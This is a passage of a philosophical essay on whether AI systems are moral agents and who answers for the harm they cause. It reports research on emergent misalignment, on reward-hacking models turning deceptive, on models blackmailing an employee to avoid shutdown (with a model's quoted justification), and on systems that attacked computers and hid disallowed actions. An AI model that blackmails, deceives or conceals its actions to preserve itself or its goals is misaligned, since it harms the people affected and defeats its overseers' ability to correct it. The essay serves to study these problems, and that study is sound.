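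Most tests are also easier than real life because they supply the relevant facts and leave out the rest. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compared six leading models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. On the usual short dilemmas, the models were generally better than the ordinary people at picking out the relevant features, weighing them and giving reasons. But when Kilov and colleagues wrote new scenarios that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, several of the models did significantly worse than people. A model that can explain why injuries matter can still overlook one. Himma illustrated this ability to notice what matters with the loaded gun, and Semler with Aleks's route home.

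Models have improved greatly since these experiments. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that the best systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and that they now seem to have the moral perception that earlier machines lacked. It recommends that readers test this by asking a capable model about any moral problem. Because of the facsimile problem, a good answer is weak evidence if the case is famous, but better evidence if it is a complicated situation in the reader's own family that nobody has written about. May doubts that current systems have moral competence but thinks that future ones might.

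Better tests should narrow the disagreement, but they are hard to design. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) built a test of whether models could reconstruct arguments from moral philosophy. They ran further experiments to check whether the test measured reasoning or only skill at following the required format, and whether the models needed the source passage at all.

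### Six thousand pieces of bad code

A strange result in recent research suggests that a badly trained model will not necessarily be indifferent to people. If machines were amoral by default, we would expect it to be.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code containing a security hole, without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model about other subjects. On a selected set of open-ended questions, it gave malicious answers about 20 per cent of the time, whereas the original GPT-4o gave none. The retrained model wrote that AIs should enslave human beings, and it gave dangerous suggestions to a user who was only bored.

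A comparison group of examples contained the same faulty code, but the users had asked for it, saying they needed it for a computer security class. Training on those examples did not produce the malicious answers, so the spread of malicious behaviour beyond code depended on the user being deceived.

This doesn't look like indifference. The indifferent delivery program would never have taken a longer route to hit a pedestrian. A model that had merely stopped caring about the bored user might have given a lazy or careless answer, but it would have had no particular reason to favour enslaving anybody.

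A better explanation is that the model had learned a contrast between good and bad from human writing, and that the new training pushed it towards the bad side. The simplest way to fit 6,000 examples of covert betrayal may be to imitate the sort of character who would betray people. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports this with its discovery of a pattern of activity inside the model that was strongest on text about morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern produced malicious answers, and weakening it reduced them. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples undid most of the damage.

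Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, reported a related finding later in 2025. A model that learned to cheat on programming exercises also became more deceptive elsewhere. This effect was much weaker if its training instructions had said that cheating was acceptable in those exercises, so that the same cheating broke no rule.

These experiments are good evidence that models have something like moral concepts, because consent, deception and permission changed what the models learned even when the code stayed the same. But the models may only track what people call bad, as Levy's anthropologist does. Malicious answers don't establish malice either, since a novelist can write a convincing murderer without being one. To be responsible even in Shoemaker's sense of attributability, an agent needs cares and commitments of its own. It is hard to credit a model with those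 if a few thousand examples can make it act maliciously and a few hundred can reverse the change.

### Bringing up Claude

Anthropic has tried to give its model, Claude, a more settled character. In January 2026 it published a long constitution that describes the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. The announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), explains that the document gives the company's reasons as well as its intentions. *Claude's Constitution* uses words like "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts and thinks some human-like qualities may be worth encouraging. It also admits that Claude's conduct may fall short.

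Its main author is the philosopher Amanda Askell. Interviewed by Valentine (2026) for *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, she says that models need a moral education much as people do, and that it would be crazy to leave this out. The aim is for Claude to understand its situation well enough to use good judgment in difficult cases.

Anthropic had a practical reason to try. In 2025 it had placed its own and other companies' models in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model working for an organisation learns from its email that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models quite often chose to blackmail him. One wrote that this was "an ethical gray area" and could be considered blackmail, but that its main directive was to serve American interests, which it couldn't do once it was shut down.

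Taken at face value, the passage shows the model identifying the moral objection and then letting its assignment outweigh it, as a zealous official might. That is neither incapacity nor complete indifference, and if the model were a moral agent, we would call it immoral. But Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) doubt this reading in *Teaching Claude Why*. They think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs tend to do in such stories. Claude Sonnet 4, the version they studied, behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

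Kutasov and colleagues then compared several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often each trained version misbehaved, averaged over three dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Further training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its ethical reasons | About 3% |
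| Nearly three times as many of those | About 1% |
| A much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advises *people* on dilemmas | About 1% |

In both the second and third rows, every training example ends with the AI doing the right thing, but including the reasons made the training far more effective. The last row is more surprising, because the AI in those examples never faced temptation itself. It only gave thoughtful advice to users who did, and the model then behaved better when it faced temptation. The advice had to be good, since without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the rate of misconduct went back up to 19 per cent.

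One of Hills's signs of moral understanding is the ability to draw the right conclusion in a similar case. Here the model carried a lesson from a user's copyright dispute to its own chance to commit blackmail, which is only distantly similar, so the results are some evidence of moral understanding. They are also evidence about motivation, at least in the thin sense in which Semler's robot has desires, because they concern what the model did as well as what it judged. They don't show that the model acted on the reasons it gave in its answers. Kutasov and colleagues point out that by "reasoning" they mean the explanation a model gives to the user, not its internal process.

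A less flattering explanation is that the model learned more about a character called Claude and got better at playing it. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution together with stories of AIs behaving admirably, and the rate of blackmail in one test fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Children learn from stories too, so this needn't count against the model. But after such training, models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thought and what they themselves thought. Kutasov and colleagues infer that the model does not fully identify with the character, which matters because we would not consider a man honest if he was honest mainly when people addressed him by his own name.

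They caution that the tests covered only a few kinds of misconduct, on fairly small models, and that training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the scores without improving behaviour on broader checks. By December, colleagues at the same company were more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that, outside any test, Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions that were not allowed.

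In *Can AI be Taught to Respect Ethical Boundaries?* (2026), the bioethicist Larry Churchill argues that agents which hide their misdeeds to avoid losing a reward have, at best, the most elementary kind of moral motivation. In his view, ethics means doing the right thing habitually and for the right reasons, and mature people follow norms because they respect them. That fairly describes what the agents lacked on those occasions. It is less clear whether they had even an elementary moral motive, because hiding something only requires knowing that somebody would object. The clever psychopath knows this, and a dog that slinks away from a chewed shoe may have some sense of it. Of all the evidence about current models, the cover-ups fit the indifferent sense of "amoral" best.

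Finding out why a model acted is also becoming harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier models could. A model's written reasoning was never conclusive evidence of whether it refrained from blackmail because blackmail is wrong, and now there may be no written reasoning to examine. Lindsey's team is working on ways to examine a model's internal activity directly, which could eventually help with the facsimile problem as well as with safety.

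It is also unclear whether Claude has a single character. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 300,000 real conversations, placed the values in Claude's answers on four scales, including one from emotional warmth to rigour, and used the scales to measure differences between versions of Claude and between languages. People also change their manner from one language to another, so some variation is compatible with having a character. The differences between versions are harder to compare with anything in human life, because each version results from new decisions by Anthropic.

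Those decisions raise the question of whether a model could reject what its makers taught it. *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public texts, observes that Claude is allowed to disagree openly and to refuse harmful requests, but that the company classifies other kinds of disagreement as misalignment. Askell says models currently need to be very responsive to human oversight. The instructions that Kutasov and colleagues used to generate their best examples likewise described an AI that argues against unjust rules but leaves the final decision to humans.

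This is sensible while nobody can verify a model's values, and a person might defer to others for the same reason. But it makes it hard to tell whether Claude could consider its goals and reject them, which mattered in the comparison with the hypnotist. Claude may defer because it was persuaded or merely because it was trained to, and its makers will treat a refusal to defer as a fault and try to correct it.

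### Ten criteria for a driverless bus

Someone deciding whether to use a model may not want to wait for answers to these questions. Brophy (2025) proposes in *Black Box Deployed* to judge language models by their observable behaviour. Brophy assumes that they have no consciousness, real understanding or moral agency, and describes them as *simulating* moral agency. They are artificial moral agents only in the sense that they make moral decisions.

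Brophy lists ten criteria, with a driverless public bus controlled by a language model as the main example. The bus's behaviour should agree with widely accepted moral principles (moral concordance), fit the circumstances (context sensitivity), and remain faithful to a set of values (normative integrity). The system should recognise that people disagree about ethics (metaethical awareness), withstand attempts to corrupt it (resilience), and accept correction (corrigibility). It should also be partly transparent, able to operate independently within ethical limits, and capable of moral imagination in situations that its training didn't cover. The tenth criterion, trustworthiness, combines several of the others.

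Suppose the bus leaves its route to take a collapsed passenger to hospital, making forty people late. It does well on at least three of the criteria if it does this reliably, doesn't do it for a passenger who is asleep, and changes its practice when paramedics ask to meet it at a stop instead. A transport authority could test all of this before the bus carried anyone. The criteria are much richer than a single blood-sugar threshold, and they suit systems whose workings nobody fully understands.

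The weak point is what Brophy calls "sound confabulation". Language models often compose their explanations after reaching a decision, and the explanation may not describe how they reached it. Brophy would accept such an explanation if it gives people a good justification that they can assess. That may be enough for judging the detour to the hospital, which was either justified or not, but it is less helpful for predicting what the bus will do next. If the bus diverted because of the other passengers' noise, it will drive past the hospital when a lone passenger collapses on a night service. Haas and colleagues therefore want evidence that a model responds to the relevant considerations. They and Brophy both use the phrase "moral competence", but Brophy uses it to mean reliably good behaviour, which is closer to what May calls performance.

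A more general objection is that competence of either kind is not agency. *Asymmetric Communication* extends Brandom's view of promises to all commitments, arguing that being committed to anything depends on one's position among other people and not on one's abilities. A law student who argues a case perfectly in her bedroom, for example, has not represented anybody. On this view, no test of behaviour could establish that a model is committed to anything, however capable it is.

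The comparison with the student only partly supports the objection. She lacks a position, but her ability makes her a reasonable candidate for one. If ability were irrelevant, the sow of Savigny would also have qualified. Tests of moral competence can therefore help identify which machines would be reasonable candidates, although passing them does not make a machine answerable to anyone.

*Asymmetric Communication* leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position. The driverless bus does not have one. The authority can retrain it or take it off the road, but the bus has no licence of its own to lose. A passenger it left on the floor could demand an apology only from the people who run it.

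## Should we stop asking whether machines are moral agents and ask who answers for harm?

The bus passenger can demand an apology from the transport authority without first deciding whether the bus is outside morality, like a storm, or acts without being able to grasp moral considerations, like an infant. Some philosophers therefore want to set aside the dispute about moral agency, which nobody is likely to settle soon, and ask who should answer for the harm that machines do.

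### A different question about the same machines

Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, think the two main sides in the dispute often mean different things by "moral agent". Johnson says a moral agent needs mental states, while Floridi and Sanders require only that it be interactive, autonomous and adaptable, so a machine could meet their definition without meeting Johnson's. Writers also disagree about whether something must be a moral agent to be responsible, or must be responsible to be a moral agent. Behdadi and Munthe doubt that more work on these definitions will help anyone decide what to do with an actual machine.

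They propose asking how far machines should take part in practices where we normally assume everyone is a moral agent. A hospital that uses the Andersons' pill-reminding robot, for example, has to decide whether nurses may trust it, whether to give it duties of its own on the night shift, and whether anyone should blame it when a patient misses a dose. On this approach, the answers depend on how valuable the robot's work is, what harm it could do, and how working with it would affect the way people treat one another. The hospital could revise its answers as the robot improved, much as parents expect more of a child as it grows up.

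Véliz replies that this leaves the practical question unanswered. The hospital still needs grounds for including the robot in a practice or leaving it out. For blame, the obvious grounds are those philosophers were already debating, such as whether the robot could understand a reproach or be bothered by it. Behdadi and Munthe allow people to bring these old arguments into the new debate, so their proposal postpones the dispute about blame more than it avoids it. The proposal works better for trust, because nurses can find out how reliable the robot is without knowing whether it has a mind.

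Behdadi and Munthe also recommend caution. They would rather mistake some machines for moral agents than exclude a real one. But mistaking a machine for a moral agent can also hurt people if its makers escape blame as a result, which worries Bryson and Véliz.

Behdadi and Munthe themselves raise another difficulty, that a standard strict enough to exclude machines may also exclude people who ought to be included. Suppose the hospital blames only those who can explain why a mistake was wrong. It might exempt a porter with a mild intellectual disability who is capable of being sorry, and blame a chatbot because it explains things well.

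### Going by appearances

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, thinks we can hold others responsible without knowing what goes on inside them, because we already do this with people. We get annoyed with a colleague without first checking that he has a mind. A court can't observe what a defendant intended, so it goes by how he behaved. Coeckelbergh would treat machines the same way, ascribing "virtual" responsibility to a robot to the extent that it appears to have free will and to know what it is doing.

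Coeckelbergh thought some judgments based on appearances were more careful than others, so he meant his account to do more than describe what people do. Virtual responsibility would call only for virtual punishment, such as making a robot look unhappy. He saw little merit in this and thought it might make society less humane. No robot of the time appeared to him to be a moral agent. He concluded that for now we should blame users and designers, and that it is up to them to show they were not responsible.

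Language models look much more like moral agents. A chatbot that has misled an airline passenger about a refund can apologise at length and explain why misleading people is wrong. By Coeckelbergh's standard, it may deserve some virtual blame. But an airline that wanted to deflect complaints would then have good reason to choose the chatbot that sounds most contrite. Coeckelbergh observes that designers can give machines whatever mask they like.

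The comparison with courts also supports him less than it seems to, because jurors care about more than appearances. If they learn that a defendant was only pretending to be confused, they change their minds, even though what they saw of him is the same.

### How a learning machine can leave nobody responsible

If we don't blame the machine, we can usually blame the people who made or used it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that this will sometimes be unjust. His argument runs roughly as follows:

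1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and the operator decides how to use it.
3. A learning machine changes its behaviour while people are using it, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict everything it will do.
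4. So there will be cases in which neither has enough control to be responsible for the harm it does.

Matthias illustrates the second step with a candle. If you burn your house down while using one properly, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. For the later steps he imagines an improved version of AIBO, Sony's toy robot dog. The robot learns that galloping saves its battery, gallops around a flat, and injures a small child. Nobody told it to gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it.

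Such an accident doesn't necessarily mean that the engineers did poor work, either. A lift system that learns by trial and error can adapt when a conference brings crowds to the 34th floor of a ninety-floor office tower for a week. But it can't learn this way without sometimes sending a lift to the wrong place.

The weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth. Although Sony could not have predicted that the robot would gallop into this particular child, it could have predicted that a toy that experiments with its own way of walking would sometimes run into people, and it could have limited the toy's speed. Matthias objects that we can't use statistics about a machine's errors to determine who is responsible, because they don't guarantee that it will make none. But we often blame people for taking unreasonable risks, and statistics help us judge which risks are unreasonable.

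Nearly twenty years after his paper, Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that nobody could close the gap without taking on the big technology companies and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". That is a different problem from the one in his paper, because when a company is rich enough to ignore the rules, we may know whom to blame but be unable to do anything about it.

### Punishing a weapon

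Matthias concentrates on the people around the machine. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, also considers blaming the machine. He imagines an AI-controlled military aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its targeting works perfectly, but perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would be guilty of a war crime.

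It might be unfair to blame the programmers if they warned the army that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The officer who sent the aircraft is a better candidate, because officers already answer for artillery shells that land off target. But a shell doesn't choose where to land, and Sparrow thinks the more the aircraft really chooses its targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer.

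That leaves the aircraft. Engineers could damage or destroy it, but Sparrow thinks punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer in a way that matters to us. For this to count as punishment, we would have to feel that we had wronged the aircraft and owed it compensation if we found out that another one had dropped the bomb. A machine that could suffer like this would be a moral patient, and its destruction would trouble us as much as a soldier's death, so there would be little point in sending it to war to save soldiers' lives.

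Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for each death. The victims' relatives are entitled to know who made the decision and why. He grants that requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but expects combat to become too fast for human approval.

Sparrow compares the aircraft to a child soldier, who acts too independently for his commander to control him fully but is too young to be responsible. This comparison seems to count against his conclusion about the officer, because most people would blame a commander more, not less, for sending a child to kill. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also rejects Sparrow's argument, and holds that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle.

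Sparrow could answer that we blame the commander for using a child at all, which is never reasonable, whereas an officer might have excellent reasons for trusting the aircraft. If so, a responsibility gap arises only when everyone involved has taken reasonable care.

### Who deleted the allergy?

Suppose a clinic manages its records with a software agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself. The manager asks it to clear up duplicate files. It treats two patients called David Jones as one person, merges their files, and deletes the note that one of them is allergic to penicillin. A doctor reads the merged file and prescribes penicillin to the allergic patient, who ends up in intensive care.

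| Who or what | Possible fault | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the language model | Released it knowing that it deleted things too readily | Warned its customers about this |
| Company that sells the records system | Let the agent delete medical notes without keeping a copy | Thorough tests had shown no such mistake |
| Clinic manager | Gave a vague instruction and didn't check the result | The company had said that checking was unnecessary |
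| Software agent | Merged the files of two different people | It may be able to explain what it did, but it can't pay Mr Jones and nobody can punish it |

If the company let the agent delete medical notes without keeping a copy, it deserves much of the blame, even though it did not foresee this deletion. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, reason the same way about agents that delete important systems. People designed the agent's training, decided what it was allowed to do, and authorised its use. Like Tollon, Medsker and Virmani think calling a system "autonomous" causes confusion because it can hide these decisions.

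Medsker and Virmani still believe there is an accountability vacuum. No single person controls the whole chain of events, agents act faster than people can intervene, and the law assumes that humans make the decisions. The European Union has also withdrawn its planned AI Liability Directive. Even when a failure can be traced to human decisions, nobody may be accountable for it. Mr Jones might know exactly who contributed to his injury and still have no legal means of making any of them pay.

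The blame can also fall on the wrong person. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes what Madeleine Clare Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to absorb the force of a crash, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a system they barely control. Here that could be the doctor, who only relied on the file.

Now suppose everyone was careful. The company kept copies and told clinics to check all merged files, and the manager checked this one but missed a line. Perhaps nobody then deserves much blame for the harm, but that can also be true when no machine learning is involved. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom died partly as a result. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing and poor investigation of earlier accidents, and two researchers who analysed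 the case found it hard to blame any one person.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that organisations should design the whole arrangement of people and machines so that at least one person understands the system well enough to answer for what it does. The clinic could appoint such a person before it started using the agent. That would be fair only if the person also had the time and authority to stop the agent, since otherwise the clinic would just be choosing in advance who takes the blame.

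### Paying without being at fault

Many legal systems already have strict liability rules, which make people pay for some kinds of harm even when they were not at fault. The owner of a tiger usually has to compensate anyone it mauls, even if the owner took care to fence it in. Under a similar rule for software agents, the company that sold the records system could have to compensate Mr Jones, whether or not it had been careless. The company profits from the system, can insure itself, and is in a good position to make the next version safer.

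Matthias similarly mentions that when an accident is nobody's fault, such as the loss of a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars, society spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. But he treats moral and legal responsibility together, and strict liability shows why we should separate them. Making a careful company pay for the harm it causes isn't necessarily unjust, even though calling it negligent would be.

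Sparrow would not be satisfied with this, because grieving relatives who receive money still don't know who decided to kill. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. The relatives would then at least have someone to question.

Behdadi and Munthe object that if wrongdoers deserve blame for what they do, nobody can remove that blame by volunteering to take it. A mother who says "Blame me" when her adult son has robbed a bank doesn't make him innocent. This objection is serious if the robot is a moral agent, but if it isn't, the general who signs is not taking anybody else's blame. Even so, signing gives the general a duty to explain and make amends for a massacre that nobody could have expected, without making the general guilty of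 it. That duty is closer to what Shoemaker calls answerability.

### Should anyone build a machine that makes moral decisions?

Companies could also try to avoid the problem by giving machines no moral decisions to make. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) want companies to stop developing artificial moral agents for sale until someone gives better reasons for building them. They use "artificial moral agent" to mean a robot that reasons about moral questions, beyond matters of safety, without human input at the time, even if it is not a moral agent in the full sense.

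Supporters of machines that reason about ethics often say they are inevitable because robots are entering hospitals and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that a machine can be in a morally serious situation without having a moral role. For example, the program Corti listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk that the caller is having a heart attack, but the person handling the call decides what to do. Similarly, a therapy dog in a care home needs to be safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics.

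Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give a similar answer to the argument that robots need ethics so that they don't hurt people. We already make dangerous machines safer without giving them ethics, by putting guards on lawnmowers and not using chainsaws around young children. If the aim is safety, engineers should call it safety, because "moral" invites people to believe that a robot cares about them. Supporters also argue that complex machines will need moral judgment because nobody can predict what they will do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that we can restrict where we use them. The Go-playing program AlphaGo is unpredictable but harmless, because it can only make moves on a board.

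Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that we should judge each kind of machine by its purpose and setting instead of arguing for or against all of them. They imagine a driverless car that can't avoid a crash and swerves into the lane with fewer pedestrians because it is programmed to maximise happiness. They think engineers could already build a crude version of this car, but leave open whether anyone should. The car would be an artificial moral agent with a very narrow range.

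Some critics doubt that a machine could have an ethics when people disagree so much about ethics. Formosa and Ryan point out that people broadly agree on the rules of war and on principles of medical ethics, and agree that killing for fun is wrong. Another worry is that if machines were moral agents, it would be wrong to use them as slaves. Formosa and Ryan answer that this worry doesn't apply to a simple car. If engineers ever built a conscious machine with free will, we would have a reason to treat it well, but not necessarily a reason not to create it, just as the wrongness of enslaving children is no reason not to have any.

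The case against building such machines is strongest where a person can easily keep the moral role, as with Corti. Even there, having a person in charge is not always enough. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes*, which had an advanced aircraft-tracking system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a military plane and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The crews of two nearby warships had identified the airliner correctly, but their captains did not object because they assumed that the *Vincennes* had better information.

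The advice to restrict the setting is also hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. One user wants a recipe, and the next asks whether to tell her dying father that his business has failed. The chatbot will affect what she does whether it gives an opinion, lists considerations or declines to answer. Its developers can plan how it should respond to such questions, but they can't foresee all of them. It therefore seems useful for the chatbot to have some ability to recognise what is at stake, even if the developers remain responsible for the result.

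### Do people blame machines?

In 2015 Bertram Malle and colleagues published one of the first experiments to compare blame for people and robots. Their 316 participants read about a train with failed brakes that was about to kill four miners in a coal mine. Either a repairman or an advanced repair robot could divert it onto a side track, where it would kill one miner instead. Participants expected the robot more than the man to sacrifice one miner to save four, and they blamed the robot more if it did nothing.

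People will rate how much a robot is to blame when an experimenter asks, and they may hold it to a different standard. Myers and Everett cite later studies in which judgments of a machine's decisions also depended on how competent it seemed, and others suggesting that its physical appearance can affect how strongly people condemn it. Coeckelbergh would not be surprised by the influence of appearance, but it is a reason to be wary of his proposal, because a robot's looks are a poor guide to whether it did wrong.

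In 2021, Gabriel Lima and colleagues reported two studies with more than 3,500 people. Participants wanted to punish automated agents that caused harm, even though they did not think the agents had mental states and did not expect the punishment to deter anyone or give the agents what they deserved.

These experiments show how people use words such as "blame" and "punish", but not whether they are right to apply them to machines. One reason is that the words have several meanings. A commuter who blames the snow for a late train isn't accusing the snow of wrongdoing, and a participant who gives the repair robot a high blame score may only mean that it was the cause, or that it is a bad robot. Researchers could partly separate these meanings by asking participants whether the robot should have known better or owes the miners' families an apology.

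Even if participants did mean that the robot was guilty, they could be mistaken. The court at Savigny apparently found a sow guilty of murder, and a survey of the village might have found that most people agreed. The survey would have shown what the villagers believed, but not whether the sow could have understood that killing a child was wrong.

Popular opinion matters to anyone deciding how to handle complaints about machines. Myers and Everett warn that people who take an intelligent machine to be a moral one may trust it too much. A company could benefit from that excessive trust in its software, and benefit again if customers mistakenly blamed the software instead of the company when something went wrong.
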